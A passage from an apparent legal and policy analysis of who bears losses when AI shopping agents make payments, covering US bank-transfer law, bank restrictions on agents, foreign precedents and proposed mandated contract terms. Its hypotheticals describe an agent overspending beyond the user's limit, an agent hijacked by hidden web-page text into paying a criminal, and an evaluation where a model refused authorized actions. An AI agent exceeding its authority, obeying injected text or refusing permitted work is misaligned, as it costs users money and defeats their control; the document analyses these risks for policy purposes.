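| When the customer tells the bank | What the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfers | $500 |
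| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any transfers after the 60th day that earlier notice would have prevented |

In the second row, the customer would owe $750 ($50 of the first $200 and all of the later $700), but the law caps liability at $500. The bank must also show that prompt notice would have prevented the later transfers. The additional amount in the third row has no cap, so a customer who never looks at statements can lose a great deal.

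Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote their PIN on their debit card. The bank must investigate a customer's timely report, generally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. If the case goes to court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer.

No agreement can waive the consumer's rights under the Act, though a bank can offer more protection. This makes the $50 liability limit a mandated term, but only for unauthorized transfers. A bank that can't raise the limit can still try to define a transfer as authorized so that the limit doesn't apply. Citi's clause takes this form.

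### An agent that overspends

Suppose the flight buyer's agent logs in to the buyer's bank account and pays the airline $900, although the buyer had typed a limit of $500. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the question is whether the buyer or the agent's provider initiated the payment. If the software is only the buyer's tool, the buyer initiated the payment, and it is not unauthorized. If the provider initiated it, the payment is still not unauthorized, because the regulation excludes transfers by a person to whom the buyer gave access to the account.

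The user probably bears the $900 with or without Citi's clause. The user's lawyer might argue that the exclusion doesn't cover an AI agent, because the official interpretation mentions only relatives and co-workers. 송 notes that it doesn't mention AI agents. But if the exclusion doesn't apply because no other person was involved, the transfer also fails to meet the definition of an unauthorized transfer, which requires another person too. The bank could add that the user has a ticket, which is a benefit even at the wrong price.

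Section H applies only to agents that use Citi's website or app, a narrower scope than the news coverage might suggest. An agent that enters the user's card number at the airline's checkout never logs in to the bank, so that purchase falls under the card agreement and the law on card payments.

### An agent that someone hijacks

If a thief breaks into the provider's systems, steals the user's bank password and empties the account, the user has a much better case. The user gave the password to the provider, not to the thief. Sharing it may have been careless, especially after a warning, but carelessness can't increase the user's liability. In 2021 the CFPB issued guidance on almost exactly this kind of clause, saying that a bank can't rely on a term that removes the protection because the user shared account information with a third party.

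So a customer who reports such a theft within two business days should lose no more than $50, whatever Section H provides. A bank might argue that by giving the agent a password the customer accepted all the consequences, including theft. But that reading would let a contract treat any use of a stolen password as the customer's own instruction, and the limit on liability would protect very few people.

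A criminal can hijack an agent without stealing a password. A web page might contain hidden text that causes the agent to send the criminal $900, using the access the user gave it. The bank could argue that the user authorized the payment, just as a customer authorizes payments made by a bookkeeper whom a fraudster has fooled. The user could reply that the criminal initiated the transfer and used the agent to carry it out.

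The bank's argument is stronger here than in the theft case. American law generally treats a payment as authorized if a fraudster tricked the customer into making it, whereas the UK now requires refunds for many such payments. The result might therefore depend on whether the attacker stole the password or deceived the agent that held it, and the user can rarely tell which. It helps the user that the bank would have to prove the payment was authorized, but the agent's provider may hold the records the bank needs.

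### An agent that keeps paying after the user stops it

A user who withdraws an agent's permission must tell the bank, and telling the provider isn't enough. Suppose the user disconnects the agent in the provider's app on Monday, but the agent keeps a working login and pays out $300 on Tuesday. The user phones the bank on Wednesday to say the permission has ended, and the agent pays out another $600 on Friday. The user probably bears the first $300. The $600 is an unauthorized transfer, because the bank already knew about the withdrawal.

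Wells Fargo follows roughly this rule for people with access to an account. Their authority continues until the customer has notified the bank and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act, unless the law provides otherwise. Citi's Section H contains no procedure for withdrawing an agent's permission and treats all the agent's actions as authorized. If Citi applied that section to payments made after a customer had revoked access, it would conflict with the Act. Customers would still be wise to change their password as well as phone the bank, because getting a refund takes longer than preventing the payment.

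### How credit cards differ

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, with no $500 tier for late reporting. The cardholder can also withhold the disputed amount during a billing dispute, whereas someone whose debit card paid for the ticket is already $900 short. In practice, card networks promise customers zero liability for unauthorized payments, according to Backbase.

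These rules give little more protection to a user whose agent overspends. Cardholders, like bank account holders, are generally liable when someone they allowed to use the card exceeds that permission. *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL, relays a warning from several banks that customers may have to pay if they authorized an AI to make purchases and it misunderstood them.

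| What happened | Payment from a bank account | Payment by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a $900 ticket despite a $500 limit | User probably bears $900 | User probably bears $900, unless a billing dispute succeeds |
| A thief uses details stolen from the agent | $50 if the user reports in time, otherwise $500 or more | At most $50 |
| The agent pays after the user withdrew permission | User bears payments made before the bank had notice | User bears payments made before the card issuer had notice |

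Users can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, but this works better for some purchases than others. A user who returns an unwanted $900 coat unopened might argue that they never accepted it. An airline ticket is harder to dispute, because the airline delivered exactly what the agent ordered and the agent accepted it on the user's behalf.

### The case for keeping agents out

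The banks' concern about fraud is reasonable. Albu reports that JPMorgan cited the risk of possibly thousands of "rogue agents" and said it would block outside agents until it had built tools to protect customers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. It is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved, and it intends to keep its restriction until there are agreed protocols on who is liable for payments that AI authorizes.

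Other banks have the same problem. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a panel said that banks built their defences for humans, not for software using a customer's credentials. The panel left open how a bank can confirm that an agent has authority and who absorbs the loss when the agent makes a mistake. Chris Ward of the US bank Truist said that banks have to stop every fraudulent transaction, while fraudsters need only one to succeed.

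Banks have a more specific complaint about Regulation E. If an agent's provider stores passwords carelessly and a thief steals them, the regulation makes the customer's bank pay for most of the loss. The bank didn't choose the provider, can't inspect its security and may have no contract with it. The provider could have prevented the theft at the lowest cost, but its terms limit what it owes the user, and the bank may have trouble recovering anything from it.

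This is a good reason for banks to block agents or demand compensation from providers, but a weaker reason to charge customers, who can't inspect the provider's security either. Banks could also make delegation less risky by giving approved agents a restricted key that works for small transfers and that the customer can cancel at any time. If customers can only let an agent pay a bill by giving it their password, some will do so.

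### $1.6 trillion that earns no interest

Another reason for banks to dislike agents is that a good one might move customers' money elsewhere. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

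A customer with $5,000 in an average checking account earns $5 a year in interest. In an account paying 3.3%, they would earn $165. If the bank has to refund all but $50 of any theft, an agent that earns the customer the extra $160 is worth using even at a fairly high risk. If the customer must bear the whole loss, the agent is no longer worth using once the chance of losing the $5,000 within a year exceeds 3.2%. A clause that makes customers liable can therefore help a bank keep its deposits, even if the bank wrote it only to deal with fraud.

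What the banks allow fits this suspicion. Read-only access lets an agent tell a customer about a better rate, but the customer still has to move the money. Citi exempts its own AI tools from Section H, and 송 treats both competition and security as motives for the banks' caution. The industry is more open to agents that spend money by card. Visa is building spending limits and approval controls for them, and Mastercard already lets approved agents make payments.

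Most of this also fits the banks' explanation. A bank knows how its own agent works, and card payments have established procedures for disputes. Apollo's economist also raised a public concern, because banks fund lending with cheap deposits, and losing them quickly could affect the wider financial system.

The banks' next decisions may distinguish the motives better. A bank worried mainly about fraud should be willing to let a tested agent move a limited sum between accounts in the same customer's name, since a thief gains little from such a transfer. If banks let agents pay shops but still forbid these transfers after the security tools are ready, protecting deposits will be the more convincing explanation.

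### The regulators' response

Wall Street executives contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in agents' financial transactions, and regulators initially welcomed the banks' restrictions in private, according to Albu. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. As of November 21, no US agency had taken a public position on the new terms, and apparently no court or regulator had tested them.

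In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to use their terms to shift liability for agents. This is consistent with the regulators' earlier approval, because a bank that blocks an agent prevents a loss, whereas a liability clause only determines who pays for one.

In US consumer finance law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The banks can argue that customers can avoid the injury by not sharing their passwords. A charge of deception would be harder to answer, because a customer who reads Section H after a theft could easily conclude that they have no right to a refund, much as the tenants in Furth-Matzkin's experiments gave up valid claims because of a void clause.

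Banks have been bound by this mandated term for almost half a century, yet at least one has published a clause that goes further than the term appears to allow. This is some evidence that fixing liability by law doesn't keep contrary wording out of contracts, but it doesn't show that customers have lost money as a result. Citi told reporters that it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing access, and its fraud department may still refund stolen money as the law requires. The banks have figures on how many claims involving agents they receive and refuse, and those figures would settle the question.

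Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A ruling may take years, partly because banks such as Wells Fargo require arbitration for most disputes and have customers waive class actions. But a customer with a claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act is in a better position than the flight buyer with a claim against an AI provider. A successful claimant can recover the actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and legal fees, so a lawyer might take a case over $900.

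## What happened when governments set the terms in other markets

No country has yet set all the terms of the contract between an AI provider and its users, but governments have tried each of the four kinds of mandate on other products. American states prescribed the text of fire insurance policies, and a federal rule stopped lenders from using loan contracts to escape buyers' complaints about a seller. Israel set up a tribunal to approve contracts in advance. Britain made banks refund victims of payment fraud. Israel's scheme, which most companies could ignore, reached far fewer contracts than the mandates that covered a whole market.

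### Fire insurance by statute

New York adopted a standard fire insurance policy in 1886, and a new version took effect in 1918 (Wood, *The Standard Fire Policy*, 1929). A third version followed in 1943. Its second page sets out the conditions in 165 lines (PropertyCasualty360, *Standard Fire Insurance Policy*, 2012). The current New York statute bars insurers from issuing a fire policy that doesn't conform to the state's text, with some exceptions (New York State Senate, *Fire insurance contracts; standard policy provisions; permissible variations*). Other states copied the form. Hawaii still requires New York's version as it stood on December 31, 1943, or an approved equivalent (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Standard form fire insurance policy*).

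*Substituting Invalid Contract Terms* notes that insurers may depart from such policies only in the customer's favour. The paper also recounts Omri Ben-Shahar's point that a court striking out a harsh clause could replace it with the most reasonable term, with one that punishes the company, or with the mildest change that makes the clause lawful. If a statute already contains the replacement term, the court can apply it. With such a statute, a judge who rejected an AI provider's $120 liability cap would know what the user was owed.

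The obvious weakness of government-set forms is that they are slow to update. New York took 32 years to replace its first standard fire insurance form and 25 to replace the second, and the third has lasted 83 years. It has survived partly because it covers loss by fire without specifying how houses must be built. It also suspends cover while an owner knowingly increases the danger, a general rule that doesn't depend on the technology of 1943.

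Most American homeowners now buy a package that adds theft, water damage and other risks to fire cover. The statutory fire text doesn't set the terms for those other risks. Many insurers based their policies on a form written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an industry body, and many people assumed that homeowners' policies were all much the same.

*Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (2011), by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found that policies differed widely between insurers and that a substantial majority of the departures from the common form reduced coverage. He had described his preliminary results more strongly in a 2010 PropertyCasualty360 article, *Policy transparency coverage floors needed for homeowners*, writing that "almost all, but not all" departures reduced coverage. He was responding to the president of an insurance industry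 institute, who he said had misconstrued the research.

Small differences in wording can be expensive. United Policyholders' *A Home Insurance Trap* reports that after a sudden electrical surge, some policies paid up to $1,000 for each damaged item and others paid up to $1,000 in total. A homeowner who lost five appliances worth $1,000 each would get $5,000 from one insurer and $1,000 from another. Only some policies covered mould and lead.

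Schwarcz found that even informed and vigilant consumers couldn't compare insurers' coverage. Feinman (2024), citing that research, writes that insurers usually don't give customers the policy wording before they buy. AI providers at least publish their terms.

The study compared wording, so it can't show whether customers with less coverage paid lower premiums. Some may have got a deal they would have accepted if they had understood it. No law had made the ISO form compulsory, so the study shows how a shared form can erode when companies are free to leave it. Schwarcz (2021), in *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts*, suggests that states should strongly consider making the ISO form a legal minimum for homeowners' policies.

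### A paragraph that follows the loan

Suppose a dealer sells a faulty car on credit and then sells the loan to a finance company. Under an old commercial doctrine, the finance company could often collect the full debt even if the car never ran, because it had bought the loan in good faith and without knowing about the fault. The buyer had to keep paying and seek compensation from the dealer, who might have gone out of business.

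The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended this for most consumer purchases with its Holder Rule, which Compliance Week dates to November 1975. The rule requires sellers who offer or arrange credit to put a specified notice in the credit contract (National Law Review, *FTC Confirms Holder Rule*, 2019). According to a submission by consumer groups (NCLC 2016), the rule lets buyers raise the seller's misconduct against whoever holds the loan.

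If the car cost $10,000 including interest and the buyer has paid $3,000, the buyer can refuse to pay the other $7,000 and claim back up to $3,000 from the lender. The lender can't lose more than the contract was worth. It can also protect itself by refusing to buy loans from dealers whose cars keep breaking down, which an individual buyer can't do.

The FTC says the rule also covers money lent by a lender who works with the merchant. Otherwise, a dealer could have avoided the rule by no longer selling loans and sending customers to a friendly lender instead. But the rule itself gives buyers no right to sue a seller who leaves out the notice, and enforcement is up to the FTC.

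The rule puts the buyer's protection in the loan contract itself, so a buyer with a broken car who checks the contract finds a paragraph that preserves the claim. By contrast, tenants in Furth-Matzkin's experiments gave up valid claims after reading a void clause in their lease. The notice uses words such as "holder" and "debtor", so some buyers may not recognize what it gives them, but it doesn't mislead them.

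Evidence of the rule's effects is thin. In 2015 the FTC asked for comments on the rule's costs and benefits. It received 19, all in favour of keeping the rule, and confirmed it unchanged in its *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Preservation of Consumers' Claims and Defenses* (2019). Nineteen comments can't show how the rule affected interest rates or whether dealers sold fewer bad cars, but the fact that no commenter asked for repeal suggests that lenders had come to accept it.

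Lenders are less content with how the FTC now interprets the rule. AFSA (2025), a lenders' association, told the agency that liability had historically stopped at the amount the consumer agreed to pay, and that the FTC had moved away from this limit in recent years. The dispute is mainly about the buyer's legal fees. A buyer with a $3,000 claim may need $8,000 of a lawyer's time to win it, so the claim can be worthless if the limit includes legal fees. But if fees are excluded from the limit, the lender can't predict its loss from the size of the loan.

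### Approval in advance in Israel

In 1964 Israel became the first country with a law specifically on the content of standard form contracts, according to *Three Modes of Regulating Price Terms in Standard-Form Contracts*, a chapter on the Israeli experience. A company could submit its contract to a board, and courts couldn't strike out the terms the board approved. The scheme was meant to give companies certainty and to have experts read the contracts on customers' behalf.

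Few companies sought the board's approval. Deutch (1985), in *Controlling Standard Contracts*, counts only about sixty submissions in 18 years. The board mainly handled competition cases and spent little time on contracts. From 1969 the attorney general could challenge unfair terms before the board, but never did. A 1982 law replaced the board with a specialist tribunal that included judges and consumer representatives. Approval now covered the whole contract and lasted up to five years. Deutch recommended the new system as a model for other countries.

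In *בית הדין לחוזים אחידים במבחן המציאות*, Galia Messika (מסיקה, 2002) examined the tribunal's files up to early 1998 and found that the reform had changed little. Companies had made 135 applications for approval, about nine a year. Only about 66 of these were voluntary, and some of those followed a threat of legal action. In other cases, a statute or a public body had required approval. The housing ministry, for instance, required it of construction firms that wanted to join its projects.

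Companies withdrew 31 applications, and officials then asked the tribunal to cancel unfair terms in only three of those cases. Some files stayed open for up to ten years. The tribunal's members were unpaid, and half the posts were empty. The tribunal gave reasons for only about a tenth of its decisions, so other companies could learn little from them. Messika found 17 articles about the tribunal in the newspaper *Haaretz*, roughly one for each year of its existence.

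Suppliers had little incentive to apply for approval because protection from lawsuits isn't worth much to a company that customers seldom sue. One supplier told Messika that approval mattered to it because it faced so many small claims. Most suppliers had no such reason to pay lawyers for a long review and then accept milder terms. AI providers would have even less incentive to apply, since arbitration clauses and low liability caps already discourage claims against them.

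Israel's travel companies faced a dispute much like the one over the $900 ticket. Their contracts commonly described the company as only an intermediary, not responsible if an airline or hotel failed the traveller. One company, Europa Tours, applied for approval in December 1986 and withdrew the application ten months later, after negotiations with the attorney general's office. The attorney general then challenged its contract. In June 1989 the tribunal approved a version without the intermediary clause.

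The approved contracts were much better for travellers than the unreviewed ones Messika compared them with. But other tour operators kept the clause, and approval didn't guarantee that a company used the approved text. Arkia Charter won approval in February 1996 and then gave customers a different contract with unfair terms. Ophir Tours waited more than four years for approval, then advertised it while some of its brochures still contained the old clauses.

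According to *Three Modes of Regulating Price Terms in Standard-Form Contracts*, credit card companies waited for their five years of protection to end and then changed their contracts. The attorney general did not challenge the new versions. The state rewrote a construction contract to the builders' disadvantage after the tribunal had reviewed it.

Israel's parliament eventually considered replacing the full protection given to approved contracts with a presumption that they were fair. In the Knesset's *הצעת חוק החוזים האחידים (תיקון מס' 4), התשע"א-2010* (2014), a committee's legal advisers expected that the companies whose contracts most needed public review would no longer apply. Israel in effect abolished advance approval in 2014, and the tribunal has largely stopped working.

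A 1989 case on flat sales began in the tribunal and reached the Supreme Court. The court held that clauses excusing builders from liability for defects were void, but said that it was for parliament to impose an expert committee's minimum standards on the whole industry. Parliament then did so, after the review of individual contracts had shown lawmakers which term to mandate.

Similar schemes without a government tribunal would probably face the same shortage of applicants. Becher has proposed that sellers could ask an independent body to certify their contracts, like a quality mark on a product. Companies would apply only if customers noticed the mark, and people who don't open a contract may not look for its certificate either.

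### Refunds for fraud victims in Britain

Since October 7, 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment companies to refund most victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. For example, a criminal posing as a builder might send a homeowner a false invoice, which the homeowner pays from a banking app. British regulators call the payment authorized because the customer made it.

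The customer's bank normally has five working days to pay, with extra time if it needs to investigate. It can then recover half from the bank that received the money. If the homeowner lost £900 and the bank deducted the maximum excess of £100, each bank would bear £400 of the £800 refund. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to find and close any of its accounts that criminals use, which the customer's bank can't do.

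A bank can refuse a refund if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary person who falls for a convincing story. This exception and the £100 excess don't apply to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover card payments or transfers abroad, so criminals have some reason to steer victims towards those.

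The scheme caps refunds at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the scheme began, after payment companies warned that large refunds could ruin smaller firms. It calculated that the lower limit would still cover more than 99% of cases.

The refund rules replaced a voluntary code, under which a victim's chances of getting money back depended heavily on the bank. In 2022 one bank refunded about a tenth of the money its customers lost, and another about nine-tenths. Under the new rules, victims have recovered nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in the cases covered, according to the regulator's early figures to mid-2025. The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they leave out claims that the rules don't cover.

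The effect on fraud itself is less clear. UK Finance, the banking trade body, counted about a fifth fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rules applied only in the last three months of that year. In the first half of 2025 the number of cases fell again, while the money lost rose by about 12% from a year earlier. Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. If they had, the number of cases should have risen, and it hadn't by then. But losses per case had grown, so there was also no sign that the refunds had made fraud unprofitable.

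Many of the scams begin on social media or by phone, but the companies that run those services pay none of the refunds. The rules divide the loss between the two firms the regulator has authority over, even though another company may have been able to stop the fraud at lower cost.

### How the four compare

| | Fire policy | Holder Rule | Israel's approval | British refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
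| Effect on price | Schwarcz didn't measure premiums | The FTC's review rested on 19 comments | The law left the main price to the company | Probably too small to see in account charges |
| Take-up | Required of insurers | Required of sellers who arrange credit | About nine applications a year | Required of banks and payment firms |
| Evasion | Insurers cut cover outside the fire text | A seller can leave out the notice | Companies withdrew or used other contracts | Fraud can move to payments outside the rules |
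| Updating | New texts in 1886, 1918 and 1943 | Kept unchanged in 2019 | Approval lasted up to five years | The regulator changed the limit before launch |
| Main complaint | Buyers can't compare the rest of the policy | Lenders object to paying legal fees | Some cases took ten years | Small firms feared large refunds |

The main theoretical objection to mandates is that they raise prices, and these cases do little to settle whether they do. British losses from this kind of fraud came to about £450 million in 2024. If banks had refunded all of it and passed on the whole cost, each of the country's roughly 55 million adults would have paid about £8 a year. The true increase would be smaller, because banks already refunded more than half voluntarily. A rise of a few pounds a year would be hard to detect in the price of a bank account, so the absence of a visible rise is little evidence of whether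 banks or their customers paid.

The evidence on take-up is stronger. Israel offered companies a real benefit, but few accepted it, first under the board and then under the tribunal. This doesn't show how a compulsory system would have worked. Unpaid members and empty posts would still have caused delays, and many more applications might have made them worse.

Comparisons between countries and products can mislead because governments usually intervene where something has already gone wrong, so a market with a mandate may do worse than one without it even if the mandate helps. Schwarcz (2025) points out that insurance differs from other consumer products in that insurers' contracts were historically alike, knowledgeable intermediaries often sell them, and state regulators approve them in advance. Any of these differences could explain why a prescribed text survived in insurance. Britain's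 move from a voluntary code to a compulsory one is closer to an experiment, since the same banks served the same kinds of customer before and after. But criminals also changed their methods during those years, and banks improved their defences for other reasons.

### Fixed terms for software that changes

A provider can change how its agent behaves without changing the contract. Israel's tribunal would have had no reason to review an approved contract again after such an update, even if the agent had started buying the wrong tickets. Providers also revise their contracts quickly. OpenAI revised its service terms twice this autumn, about six weeks apart, whereas Ophir Tours waited more than four years for a decision on one contract.

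The fire policy suggests a way around this, which is to write terms that name the loss. Such terms can stay the same while the technology changes. For example, "the provider refunds purchases above the user's price limit" would apply to both this year's model and the next one.

The cost of keeping the promise changes with each update. In the flight example, refunds cost the provider $1.80 a booking at an error rate of 0.2%. If a faulty update raised the rate to 2%, they would cost $18, nearly a month's subscription. The provider would notice within days and could restore the previous version. A fire insurer can't reverse an increase in losses this way, but it has decades of loss records to help it set premiums. A provider may have only a week's experience with its newest model.

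A faulty update can also harm many users at once, because all of a provider's customers may be using the same agent. A kitchen fire normally damages only one policyholder's house. If 10,000 people booked flights on the day of a bad update and half got a useless $900 ticket, the refunds would come to $4.5 million. Britain's £85,000 limit on each claim wouldn't reduce that total, because each claim would be far below the limit. A limit on the provider's total payouts would help it survive but leave some users unpaid.

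Both the Holder Rule and the British scheme let customers claim from a company they already deal with, without first working out which company was at fault. That would suit users of agents, who often can't tell. The provider could then recover part of the refund from the other companies, as a bank does in Britain.

Dividing the loss equally would be simple, but each company has less incentive to prevent the loss as more companies share it. The $2 software fix in the flight example avoids $7.20 in refunds. A provider that bore half of every refund would save $3.60 and would still install the fix. If four companies shared each refund equally, the provider would save only $1.80, less than the fix costs, and wouldn't install it. Britain's equal split makes most sense where both companies can help reduce the loss. In the flight example, the airline sold an ordinary ticket at its advertised price,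 and charging it a quarter of the refund wouldn't make the agent read instructions more accurately.

The exception for gross negligence might need rewriting for agents. A British bank has to show that its customer was very careless about a particular fraud. An AI provider could say that the user ignored its general instruction to supervise the agent, which would be true of nearly everyone. The exception would be fairer if it depended on what the confirmation screen showed the user just before the purchase.

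Publishing results by company may be the easiest feature to copy. Britain's regulator could show that one bank refunded nine times the share of its customers' losses that another did, which nobody could have learned from the banks' terms. Providers could report wrong purchases and refunds for each version of an agent, along with its total number of purchases. Users would then have some basis for choosing between agents, and a regulator could see within weeks whether an update had made one worse.

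## Proposals for mandated terms in AI agent contracts

No legislature has yet written a standard contract between AI providers and their users, but academics, a European law institute and several US senators have drafted parts of one. They largely agree that an agent should stay within its instructions, ask before taking costly steps and keep records that the user can see. They agree less on who should pay when an agent fails to do so, and few explain how a user would recover the money if, for example, an agent bought a useless $900 ticket.

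### Duties of loyalty and care

The Loyal Agents project wants providers to accept such duties voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) sets out a template contract in which the provider promises to carry out the task, put the user's interests first, take reasonable care, obey the user's limits and disclose conflicts of interest. A separate file records what the user has authorized, including spending limits, approved sellers and how much the agent may do on its own. The flight buyer's "refundable, under $500" would go into that file. If the agent ignored it, the provider would have broken a written promise, and the buyer wouldn't have to persuade a court that the provider was their legal agent.

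Greenwood expects some providers to see a commercial advantage in accepting these duties, as companies that sell software to law firms already do. Those companies often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal protection for what they tell their lawyers. But few consumers would notice whether a contract included that clause, whereas a law firm will refuse to buy software without it. None of the four large consumer services the project surveyed in April had accepted these duties. Greenwood also suggests that providers offer them as part of a premium service, which would not protect people on the ordinary plan.

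He tested whether a model would keep to such a contract by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the contract's list of duties. The model offered the user a chance to confirm or correct the action in all 40 consumer scenarios. A second model, which judged each response as a whole, passed only 33, and some of the failures were refusals to do things the user had authorized. The scenarios were few and invented, and GPT-4o mini is an old model, so these scores don't predict how current agents would behave. But they suggest it is easier to check whether an agent asked before paying than whether it was loyal. A form that courts and payment companies have to apply should therefore rely on specific promises where it can.

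*AI Agents are not ready* goes further and argues that software can't fulfil a duty of loyalty at all, because its behaviour results from training, provider policies and instructions that the user never sees. This is a good reason not to ask judges whether a model was loyal. It is a weaker objection to a rule against secret commissions from sellers, since a court can check the provider's accounts for such payments.

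A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would make similar duties compulsory. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft on June 29, and his office announced on July 21 that he was introducing the bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). According to a summary from his office, an agent would have to follow the user's directions, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and give the user real-time records of what it does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the duties as non-waivable, which would make them mandated terms.

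The bill might still not help the flight buyer. It applies to agents that deal with a "large online platform provider", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a booking on a small airline's website could fall outside it. The provider would only have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The Federal Trade Commission could remove repeat offenders from a register, but that wouldn't refund the buyer. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that some of the bill's prerequisites don't exist yet, such as a way for users to understand what their agents are doing.

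### Rules on who pays

Fellows of the European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, adopted a set of rules on digital assistants on April 15, 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. They cover the design and supply of digital assistants, the contracts that assistants make and the supplier's liability to third parties, and they impose lighter obligations on smaller businesses.

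The European Law Institute treats an assistant as the consumer's tool, so a consumer whose assistant buys a flight would usually be bound to the airline. In the *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the commentator Tang worried that the rules might be unfair to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also thought that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation. Both concerns are hard to address at once, because the consumer has to pay for an unpredictable purchase if neither the seller nor the supplier does.

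*Delegation Rights* would make the provider responsible for out-of-scope actions, and the platform responsible for negligent security on its own site and for shutting out approved agents without good reason. The paper doesn't assign losses from an honest but vague instruction, the case most likely to cause disputes.

Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would judge a provider by how it designed the agent. The agent would have to ask before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it was still doing what the user wanted, and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. A court could see whether these features existed without assessing the model's decisions. It could also hold missing logs against the company that controlled them. Yao compares a user who sets a goal but not a method to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not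 liable for how the contractor does the job. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against real court decisions, and that users may get used to approving everything.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that whoever accepts a service is responsible for relying on it, so the agent's owner is responsible for the agent and the user has final responsibility for using it. In his view, a user who accepts the terms takes on the risk of anything short of a serious bug. This argument depends on the user being free to refuse. The flight buyer could have chosen not to use an agent, but had no chance to refuse the $900 ticket it bought without asking.

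The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the proposal that deals most directly with contract terms. It would prohibit terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. It would also make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Unlike the EU's new product liability rules, it counts financial injury as harm.

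The bill would void such terms and forbid companies to include them. Individuals and attorneys general could sue over a prohibited clause, which might lead companies to leave it out. Even a void clause could discourage people with valid claims if it stayed in the contract. As a federal statute, the bill could also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to prevent class actions, which California couldn't do in *Concepcion*.

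The proposal has gaps, though. A court might find a $240 cap unreasonable compared with a $900 ticket, or reasonable compared with a $20 subscription. The ban doesn't clearly cover indemnities. To prove a design defect, the buyer would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, though a confirmation screen would be a good example. The definition of "deployer" is broad enough to include someone who uses AI for personal purposes, and a deployer can be liable in place of a bankrupt developer. A literal reading might therefore make a consumer liable for a failed provider's agent.

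Pandit and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers limit companies' ability to make users liable for things users can't control, and consider adding clauses that do this to the list of unfair terms. They also want terms to make clear whether a clause applies, so that consumers don't have to research the law themselves. That would rule out phrases such as "as far as the law allows".

| Proposal | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
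|---|---|---|
| Loyal Agents contract | Template for providers | Voluntary |
| European Law Institute rules | Model law | Adopted by the institute in April 2025, not in force |
| *Delegation Rights* | Economic theory | Scholarship |
| "Reasonable Agent" standard | Proposed standard for US courts | Scholarship |
| Pandit and colleagues | Recommendations for EU authorities | Scholarship, also submitted to the EU's consultation |
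| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | Not passed |
| AI AGENT Act | US Senate bill | Not passed |

BillTrack50's *US S2937* shows that the AI LEAD Act has been in committee since the senators introduced it on September 29, 2025. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The liability provisions could return in another bill, since a draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn has sections with the same headings. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used a hearing on September 30 to promote another bill, which would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. That bill might not cover mistakes such as a wrong ticket. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

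### Eight clauses for a standard form

Together, the proposals supply most of what a mandated contract would need. The amounts and periods below are only illustrations.

| Clause | What it would provide | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope of authority | The agent may do only what the user's instructions and recorded limits allow | Loyal Agents, AI AGENT Act |
| 2. Confirmation | Before paying more than $100, the agent shows the price, the main conditions and the user's limits, and waits for an answer | Yao |
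| 3. Logs | The provider records each task and gives the user the record on request. If it can't, a court presumes that the user's account is true | AI AGENT Act, Yao |
| 4. Reversal | The provider reports each purchase immediately, cancels it on request if the seller allows this, and accepts complaints for 60 days | US rules on bank transfers |
| 5. Provider's liability | The provider refunds losses from actions that break clause 1 or 2, and can then recover the money from anyone else at fault | *Delegation Rights* |
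| 6. User's responsibility | The user bears losses from instructions the agent followed correctly, and from conditions the user approved on a clear screen | *Delegation Rights*, Yao |
| 7. Minimum cap | The provider can't limit its liability for a task to less than the agent was able to spend | AI LEAD Act |
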